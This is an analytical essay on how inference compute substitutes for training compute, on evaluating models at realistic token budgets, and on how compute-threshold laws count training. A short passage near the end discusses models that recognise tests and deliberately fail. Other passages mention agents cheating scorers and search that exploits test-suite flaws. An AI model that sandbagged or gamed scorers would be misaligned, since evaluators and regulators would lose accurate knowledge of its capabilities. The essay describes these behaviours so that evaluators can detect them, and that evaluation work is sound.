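For each token a model reads or writes, it does about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as many, because working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice the work of producing the prediction. The usual estimates are:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

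Some models run only part of their network for each token, and for these only the active parameters count.

A model with 10^11 active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the EU's threshold. Suppose a user has this model make 1,000 attempts at a task, each 100,000 tokens long. The attempts use 10^8 tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, about two millionths of the training compute. Adding the two gives 9.00002 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total barely changes even if the search turned a failure into a success.

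The estimate for inference is too low when outputs are long. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) includes the compute used by attention, the operation through which each new token draws on earlier ones. This compute grows with the square of the output's length. For a model with 100 layers and an attention width of 10,000, attention adds 50% to the compute for a 100,000-token output and multiplies the compute for a million-token output by six. In the example, the search would take 3 × 10^19 FLOP, still a tiny fraction of the training compute.

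Half a million such searches take 10^25 FLOP in total, more than the training did. But 500 million single attempts take the same amount, so the total doesn't distinguish a few hard searches from many easy questions.

Large inference totals are also normal for widely used models. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gives the example of a developer who uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training allows a tenth of the inference, the developer can serve users equally well with 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. In general, if β orders of magnitude of training replace α of inference, total compute is lowest when training's share is α/(α + β). For plausible rates, training and inference then use comparable amounts. Adding lifetime inference would therefore roughly double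 the figure for a widely used model, however its users worked with it. To judge capability on one task, an analyst has to count the inference for that task and convert it into training compute at a rate based on performance.

### The first exchange rates

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the conversion rate between training and inference compute for Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method that learns by self-play and uses tree search to choose moves, and had saved versions of them play on a 9 × 9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a network could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search compute (a reduction of 1.18 orders of magnitude), until the search was down to a single node.

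Jones was surprised that search compute substituted so easily for training compute, given how much smaller the search budgets were. The suggested explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. The largest training runs took about 10^17 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the EU's threshold. Each network's strength also levelled off as its search tree grew.

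Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson collected rates for several techniques in 2023. Epoch AI reproduces their estimates of how far each trade extends, in orders of magnitude:

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | 3 | 6 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning (removing weights) | about 1 | about 1 |
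| Smaller model, more training data | 1.2 | 0.7 |

One order of magnitude of training compute is usually said to be worth one to two of inference compute. Forethought expresses this as one order of inference being worth 0.5 to 1 of pretraining. These figures apply only to replacing training with inference. The developer in the last row of the table does the opposite, adding 1.2 orders of training to save 0.7 of inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the same study for the estimate that saving one order of inference this way, or through distillation, takes one to two orders of training. So in either direction, a developer usually has to add more than one order of one kind of compute to save one order of the other. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* adds that the trade works only over a limited span, often a few orders of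 magnitude.

The kind of training matters too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines philosopher Toby Ord's estimate from OpenAI's two charts for o1. On a mathematics test, 100 times as much inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI treats the figure with caution because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts have few points, and in later work one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as another.

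### The August 2026 analysis

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the conversion rate in public test results of recent language models. The paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, responds to Ord's argument that inference could undermine compute thresholds. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement based on such thresholds.

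The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, and the training compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The four main benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by number of output tokens, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Ruiloba Portilla also did this separately for models grouped by training compute and by half-year of release, which gave a curve for each group.

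In every release period, scores rose with the number of tokens and then plateaued. Models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference can replace only a limited amount of training and that the best results need both.

The plateau is weaker evidence than it looks, because each curve connects results from different models. The models in the highest token band may use more tokens than they need, and scores on the easier benchmarks are already near the maximum. Showing that extra tokens stop helping a particular model would require testing that model with increasing token budgets.

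The exchange rate comes from a single comparison on GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, one group of models needed 1.6 million output tokens, and a group with ten times as much training compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is 1.16 orders. The published figure may come from mistaking a factor of 14 for 1.4 orders. The corrected rate is still rough because the training-compute bands are half an order of magnitude wide. The models in the two groups could therefore differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders, which would put the rate between 0.8 and 2.3. The training compute of most closed models is also an outside estimate.

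Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. If developers choose the model size that makes best use of their training compute, the number of parameters grows with the square root of that compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute then has about a third of the parameters, so 14.4 times as many tokens take only 4.5 times as many FLOP, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more. Real models often depart from this rule, so the correction can be smaller. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. With that ratio, the rate would be about 1.0 instead of 0.66.

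These differences matter for large searches. If the trade held that far, 100 times as much inference would replace 27 times as much training at a rate of 1.4, 53 times at 1.16, and about 1,100 times at 0.66. The correction therefore makes the original figure less reassuring.

The two gpt-oss models also show how much the rate depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at low and high reasoning effort. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on harder benchmarks. These results suggest that inference substitutes for training least effectively on harder tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla writes the opposite. If a small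 model gains little from thinking longer about a hard problem, more inference is a poor replacement for the training it lacks.

Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens. The token budget at which scores peaked also grew on most benchmarks, though not on the long-document test, so a plateau measured in one year is a poor guide to the next year's models. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. In most periods, the run with the most tokens did not have the highest score, so some models were already using more tokens than was useful.

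The data cover single answers of varying length, not repeated sampling with a filter, which Ruiloba Portilla names as a subject for further work. The 1,000 attempts in the worked case are repeated sampling with a filter, so the plateaus don't show where more attempts would stop helping.

### Smaller models, trained for longer

Exchange rates usually compare existing models, but a developer who expects users to search can also train a different model. The standard Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best predictions for a fixed amount of training compute if the user draws one output. In April 2026, Roberts, Cho and colleagues worked out what changes when the user draws k outputs, in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*.

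One study set separate compute budgets for training (6 × parameters × tokens) and inference (2 × parameters × k, where k is the number of attempts). Halving the parameters then allows twice as many training tokens and twice as many attempts. Each attempt may be weaker, but the chance that at least one succeeds can still rise. To find the best balance, the study fitted its formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Both of its methods, one based on prediction error and the other on accuracy, favoured much smaller models and many more training tokens than the Chinchilla rule does.

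One comparison used 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP of training and 2 × 10^9 FLOP of inference per token position, shared among the attempts. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best model under the Chinchilla rule had 455 million parameters. The budgets allow about 9 billion training tokens and two attempts per question for that model, or about 115 billion tokens and 27 attempts for a model with 37 million parameters. The smaller model found the right word at least once for 49.9% of the passages, compared with 27.3% for the larger one. Small, heavily trained models performed best on all eight tasks. Fine-tuning reduced the shift towards small models but did not reverse it.

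Training compute therefore describes a model less completely. The 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the worked case could instead train a model with 10^10 parameters on 1.5 × 10^14 tokens, if that much good data existed, and the same inference compute would then allow ten times as many attempts. Developers have been moving toward smaller models trained on more data because small models take less compute to serve. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about half every 15 months relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends.

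The experiments stop below a billion parameters, so the predictions for frontier models extrapolate a long way. The experiments also count a question as solved if any attempt is correct, which amounts to assuming a perfect checker picks out the correct one.

### Falling prices

Inference is also getting cheaper, although estimates of the pace vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla calculated that the cost of running Artificial Analysis's combined set of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 per year across several fixed levels of capability. Weighting the estimates by precision gave a factor of 32,000 per year, mostly because of o1's very high price at one level. Without that level, the weighted estimate was 27. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. It used the price of a whole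 benchmark run, which accounts for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the decline at a factor of 13 per year.

Only part of this price drop comes from tasks requiring less computation. Prices also drop because chips improve and companies compete. Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which have little markup because many companies can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the remaining improvement, a factor of about 3 per year, to better algorithms. For GPQA Diamond, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a factor of 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Some of this gain comes from extra training that made models more efficient to run, so it is not entirely separate from training compute.

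If efficiency improves 3 times per year, a fixed amount of inference compute can do nine times as much after two years, so any training equivalent of an inference budget needs a date. Counting tokens instead of compute doesn't give a stable measure either. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach the same score that December. The cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive.

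Although prices have fallen, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, as models grew and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of the run constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while the raw computing power of its chips grew by a factor of 2.6.

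### A weighted sum of logarithms

Since adding FLOP hides the search, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose adding logarithms instead:

score = a · log(training compute) + b · log(inference compute)

In this formula, a tenfold increase in inference compute counts the same whatever the starting amount. The source gives no values for a and b and describes the formula as imperfect. The ratio between them can be calculated from an exchange rate. If it takes x more orders of magnitude of inference compute to make up for one order of magnitude less training compute, then a/b = x. Whether a formula like this could serve as law is a separate question.

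In the worked case, 1,000 attempts instead of one add three orders of magnitude to the inference compute for the task. The training compute that would have given the same result depends heavily on the rate:

| How the search counts | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|
| Added as FLOP | 9.00002 × 10^24 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive to check (1.45 for 1, up to its limit) | 9 × 10^25 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check (2 for 1) | 2.8 × 10^26 |
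| Rate from Hex (1.18 for 1) | 3.2 × 10^27 |

The last row extends the rate slightly beyond the range that Jones tested. Across the three exchange rates, the same search is equivalent to 10 to about 350 times the original training. The formula also has no plateau, so without the limit on the trade, the second row would be 1.1 × 10^27, about 12 times higher.

The score also depends on which inference compute goes into the formula. If analysts use the total over a model's lifetime, a popular chatbot would score higher than an identical model with few users. If they use the compute per task instead, the score varies with the task and user they choose.

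No single pair of weights is likely to fit every model or method. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which extra training increases the benefit of each further sample until the effect levels off, so the conversion rate changes during training. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) tested letting a model look up documents from a pretraining dataset when it answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, this helped as much on a test of general knowledge as multiplying training compute by 3.56, and a combination of methods helped as much as multiplying it by at least 11. The multipliers differed between subjects.

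Extra inference compute does not always improve a model's performance. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) tested trained models that were changed to pass each token through some of their layers twice, which adds about 25% to the FLOP per token. After the same short fine-tuning, the loop raised the average score of a model with 0.8 billion parameters from 44.2% to 48.3%, but made no significant difference at 4 or 9 billion. The weighted sum would count the extra compute equally for all three models.

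### Tasks without a reliable checker

Villalobos and Atkinson's two rows for repeated sampling both describe drawing many outputs and picking one, but the trade extends to six orders of magnitude of inference when answers are easy to check and only 1.45 when they are hard to check. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found that the share of problems with at least one correct sample often grows steadily with the logarithm of the number of samples, over four orders of magnitude. But a user benefits only if the correct sample can be identified, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that the gains tend to level off when a reward model or a majority vote is used to choose it.

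*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. Extra inference compute helps more than extra training compute when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. The exchange rate between them therefore depends on the quality of the reward model as well as on the amount of each.

Most published conversion rates come from mathematics, programming and science questions with known answers. They may carry over to tasks where an attempt clearly works or fails, such as breaking into a computer system. They are a poor guide to tasks such as writing a sound policy or planning a research programme, because nobody can quickly tell which of 1,000 attempts is best. For these tasks, search may be worth much less training compute than the benchmarks suggest.

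Even a reliable exchange rate would not measure pressure on a proxy, because it compares the compute behind two equal scores, not how each system reached its score. Suppose one developer raises a coding model's pass rate by pretraining it with ten times as much compute. Another gets the same pass rate from the smaller training run by drawing 15 programs and submitting the one that passes the most tests. An exchange rate based on the pass rate treats the two as equal. But the selection ratio, counted from each developer's own pretrained checkpoint with the test suite as the proxy, is 1 for the first system and 15, or 3.9 bits, for the second. If the tests have a flaw, only the second developer has selected for programs that exploit it.

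A benchmark score may keep rising after the true score has peaked, so a plateau on the benchmark doesn't show where that peak was. If the benchmark uses the same tests as the search, an exchange rate based on its scores would make an overoptimized system's search look equivalent to more and more training, even as the system's programs got worse.

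## Testing a model at the inference budget it will be used with

An evaluator can learn what search adds to a model by running it with as much inference compute as its users will have, without an exchange rate between training and search. Many safety tests use much less compute than that. Suppose a model completes a certain cyberattack in one attempt out of 50, and each attempt takes 50 million tokens. An evaluator who runs five attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who runs 100 attempts with the same weights has an 87% chance of at least one. An evaluator who stops every attempt at 2.5 million tokens will never see a success, however many attempts they run.

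Tests of a model's responses to risky prompts have the same weakness. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that safety evaluations in the style of AIR-BENCH draw one or three answers per prompt. They also set the temperature to 0, where a model nearly always repeats its most likely answer, so they can't estimate how often it fails under repeated use. Even at an ordinary temperature, three safe answers in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63% on that prompt.

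An average success rate is also a poor guide to what repeated attempts would achieve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% success rate, ten attempts at each would solve 99.9% of them. With the results METR found, ten attempts would solve about two-thirds, plus any tasks whose chance of success was too small to show up in six runs.

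### The argument of "The Inference Gap"

*The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that the EU AI Act and developers' own safety policies assume that training largely determines capability. It names three gaps that follow from this assumption:

- **Threshold decoupling:** a developer can keep a training run below a legal threshold and reach frontier-level capability through inference.
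- **Evaluation staleness:** a safety assessment made before release, at a fixed inference budget, doesn't describe what the model can do when it reasons for longer.
- **Reasoning opacity:** auditors need to observe how a system reaches its decisions, but developers may hide its written reasoning, and visible reasoning doesn't reliably reflect the real process.

The paper adds that agents make all three gaps worse. It proposes evaluations that account for the inference budget, and reasoning logs for regulated applications. The logs would help only to the extent that the reasoning is faithful, and the paper expresses doubt that it is. The size of the threshold gap depends on exchange rates and plateaus that researchers have measured only roughly. The evidence for evaluation staleness is much better.

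### Success against token budget

Most of that evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its suite of short hacking exercises only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

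In a study of seven models on two simulated attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and the operator needed no special skill to get them. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (released in August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

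AISI notes that the success rate grows roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 4 points, going from 20% to 60% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as many tokens.

The budget also changes a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success on AISI's hacking exercises, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes AISI's human experts 12 hours. Across models released over the preceding year, the horizon grew about 60% faster at the larger budget, so its doubling time was about 38% shorter. Testing only at the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both the models' capability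 and its growth.

AISI researchers then looked beyond cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models large inference budgets on five benchmarks. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and it replaced its earlier work with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. In half of the attempts, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was correct.

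| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

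The two large gains have margins of error almost as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The software benchmarks gained little because evaluators already run them with large token budgets. AISI puts the gain on the same two benchmarks at about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A claim that more compute no longer helps therefore means little unless it includes both budgets being compared.

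McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as still rising if it ends with a slope of at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is 0.3 points over the last doubling. This test is fragile on a small benchmark, because with 12 problems and five attempts at each, a single late success adds 1.7 points. AISI also warns that its cyber curves and plateaus could shift with larger samples.

### METR's time horizons

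METR's standard method is to give an agent six runs at each task, up to a token and time limit. Before the runs, staff choose a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, using a separate small set of tasks. Afterward, they check whether the token budget was large enough and whether the agent cheated the scorer.

By May 2026, the best models were solving so many of the hardest tasks that METR labelled all horizons above 16 hours unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Larger token budgets can't narrow such an interval, because only tasks that the model fails can put an upper limit on its ability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could also shift horizons by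 a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

METR changed its task suite in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Nobody can check success automatically on tasks like these, and AISI finds that extra compute seems to help most where agents can check their own work.

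Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically scored tests exaggerate what models can do in real work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam acknowledges the objection that the index behind the extrapolation may not be the ideal measure. Naam's argument is compatible with AISI's findings, because a small budget can understate performance on tasks with a clear answer while scores on those tasks overstate performance on messier work.

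### What evaluators have to do now

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, further training or larger budgets. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to adapt test-time compute (another name for inference compute), scaffolding and tools so that evaluations don't underestimate a model. Their elicitation must at least match that of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios and the way they expect customers to use the model.

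Developers' policies contain similar language. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for testing systems at their highest-capability settings with the best available scaffolds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 listed six months' worth of improvements in elicitation as one trigger for a new full assessment.

These texts weaken the claim in *The Inference Gap* that existing frameworks don't address inference. But their standard, matching a realistic attacker, doesn't include a token budget. Two developers could each believe they had met it, test at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens respectively, and report horizons as far apart as 2 and 14 hours.

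### Choosing and reporting the budgets

An evaluator can make that standard concrete in six steps.

1. Fix the most that an actor could plausibly spend on the task. At $2 per million tokens, $10,000 buys 5 billion tokens, or 100 attempts of 50 million each.
2. Run several budgets up to that limit, varying both the length and the number of attempts. One long attempt can also supply the results for shorter ones if the evaluator records when it succeeded, provided the agent doesn't pace itself to the budget.
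3. Plot success against the logarithm of the tokens used, and state whether the curve is still rising at the end.
4. Extrapolate only with stated uncertainty. The evaluator can hold back the largest budget, predict its result from the smaller ones and publish the error. AISI still lists forecasting from cheaper runs as an open question.
5. Report the cost per success, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.
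6. Retest when better tools appear or prices fall.

The budget per attempt that looks most dangerous can change when we compare cost per success instead of success rate. Suppose attempts of 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens succeed 1%, 8% and 20% of the time, and always use their full budget. At $2 per million tokens, a success costs an average of $500, $250 and $500, respectively. The longest attempts succeed most often, but an attacker with $10,000 can expect 40 successes from the medium ones and 20 from either of the others. If prices fall tenfold, the same attacker can buy 1,000 of the longest attempts instead of 100, so a test that stopped at 100 no longer covers as many attempts as the attacker can afford.

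The best split between the length and number of attempts also depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks where the agent's changes to its environment persist, such as edits to files on a computer.

### Checking what heavy search selects for

These steps measure how high a score can go, but not whether the selected output still serves the true objective or only satisfies the scorer. McFadyen and colleagues' curves can't show a decline because they count only the best submission so far in each attempt. When the researchers scored the first or last submission instead, in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting the best submission is right for an attacker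 who can see whether an exploit worked, but a patient asking a medical question may get the last one.

Scorer errors matter more as the number of submissions grows. For Humanity's Last Exam, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and with feedback an attempt ended at the first answer it accepted. On this benchmark, it took 13 submissions to reach 90% of the gain from resubmission with feedback. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, and its errors are independent, 13 different incorrect answers have a 12% chance of producing a false success. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from incorrect answers that the judge accepted.

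To check for this, the evaluator can have an independent judge score the output that the deployed system would return at each search budget, then look for the budget where those scores peak, as a developer would when setting the budget. Repeating the run with the selection scores shuffled among the candidates separates the effect of selection from that of the extra compute.

With agents, the evaluator also has to examine the attempts that the system discards, because they may have deleted files or contacted other people before the system selected an output. If one attempt in 1,000 does something forbidden, 100 attempts have a 9.5% chance of including at least one that does, whichever output the system returns. METR's process for reviewing its own runs would suit this purpose. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then review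 the flagged runs.

### Cost, scaffolds and models that recognize tests

Testing at large budgets is expensive. AISI's hacking suite has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each with a cap of 50 million tokens could use almost 18 billion tokens per model. Attempts that succeed early use fewer. The cost is predictable because the evaluator sets the number of samples in advance, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* argues for its own method. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point where more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

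The shortage of sufficiently hard tasks is harder to fix. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that new benchmarks become more expensive to create as models improve. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says money isn't the only obstacle. METR had built a set of long programming tasks with Epoch AI, and models seem to have partly saturated it while it was still in development.

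The same post also criticizes METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools behind much of the practical progress of 2025. METR now lists both among the scaffolds it can choose from, but no evaluator can try every scaffold that users might build. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound. A test with one set-up can therefore prove that a model can do something, but not that it can't do it with another. Anyone who relies on a failure needs a safety margin for better tools.

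A model that recognizes a test may also fail on purpose. Repeated attempts can expose this if the model doesn't do it every time. Suppose it could succeed in half of its attempts but deliberately fails nine out of ten. Its success rate drops to 5%, but 100 independent attempts will almost certainly include a success. If it recognizes the test and fails on purpose every time, the curve stays flat at every budget, just as it would if the model lacked the ability. The evaluator can then fine-tune the model on a few solved examples and test it again. An improvement too large to have been learned from those examples would suggest that the model had been holding back.

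## What training-compute laws count and what they leave out

A developer has to run safety tests on a model only if a law or one of its own commitments covers that model. The main laws on advanced AI cover models based on their training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article republished by the Institute for Law and AI, traces the first such threshold to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on entering office. The EU and three American states now have laws of their own.

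| Law | Where it applies | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or models that the European Commission designates | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
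| New York, RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, October 2026) gives the same thresholds for the EU, California and New York. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the New York revenue test, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audit rule. The three state laws resemble one another because, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's inspired the other two. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes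 all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### What counts as training

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, so two people can disagree about the figure for the same model. Most published estimates count less than the laws do, because they cover only the final pretraining run and leave out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and test runs.

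The EU AI Act counts training compute cumulatively. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the count includes all compute used to improve a model before its release, and the Act lists pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as examples. Reinforcement learning isn't listed, but it counts because its purpose is to improve the model before release. This includes the compute used to generate the model's outputs during reinforcement learning.

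California's definition is narrower in that it doesn't mention synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model has written. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

| Use of compute | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
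| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Sampling during reinforcement learning | Counts | Probably counts, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Unclear |
| Inference after deployment | Does not count | Does not count |

New York and Illinois also choose which models to regulate based on how developers trained them, so inference after deployment doesn't bring a model under any of the four laws.

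The row on synthetic data matters when a developer distills search into a model. Suppose a model with 10^11 active parameters writes 5 × 10^12 tokens of candidate solutions. A test suite picks the best of every 100, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those. Writing the candidates takes 10^24 FLOP, while fine-tuning on the selected 1% takes 3 × 10^22. The EU count includes both. If California's count includes only the fine-tuning, it is lower by a factor of about 34 and omits the stage where all the selection on the test suite happened.

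Whether the sampling counts then depends largely on what the developer calls the procedure. Sampling solutions, keeping the best and training on them is a simple form of reinforcement learning, and if the developer calls it that, the sampling probably counts under California's law. The developer could also describe the same steps as generating synthetic data and then fine-tuning. A court might still treat the sampling as part of a "material modification", but the definition doesn't settle the question.

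Data from deployed systems raises a similar problem under the EU AI Act. A company may run a search for paying customers and later train its next model on the winning outputs. The Act's wording covers activities "intended to enhance" capabilities, so the company could argue that the search compute doesn't count because it was used to serve customers.

### One developer, counted several ways

A developer might use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain a model with 10^11 active parameters, then another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, including sampling, for reinforcement learning against a test suite. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% above the EU threshold and about a ninth of California's and New York's.

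Sampling alone can determine whether the model crosses the EU threshold. Suppose the developer samples four programs for each one it uses to update the weights. For each token in an update, sampling takes 8 FLOP per parameter (2 for each of four tokens) and the update takes 6, so sampling makes up 57% of the reinforcement learning compute, or 1.14 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What goes into the count | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
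|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and weight updates | 9.9 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and all reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Pretraining, with search at deployment instead | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |

The third row gives the EU count. The provider has to notify the Commission and meet the Act's duties for models with "systemic risk". That term covers risks that come with the most capable general-purpose models and could affect the EU as a whole.

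In the last row, the developer skips reinforcement learning and has its product write 64 programs per request and submit the one that passes the most tests. Suppose reinforcement learning would have raised the average test score of a single program to exactly the average score of these submissions. Both systems then have a selection ratio of 64, or 6 bits, counted from the pretrained checkpoint with the test suite as the proxy. Both may exploit any flaw in the test suite, but only the system trained with reinforcement learning crosses the training-compute threshold.

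The developer doesn't necessarily save any compute this way. If a program and its reasoning take 10,000 tokens, the 63 extra programs take about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP per request. After 16 million requests, the search has used as much compute as the reinforcement learning would have. A service with a million users who each make one request a day reaches that number in 16 days. The search happens after deployment, so the legal total stays at 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

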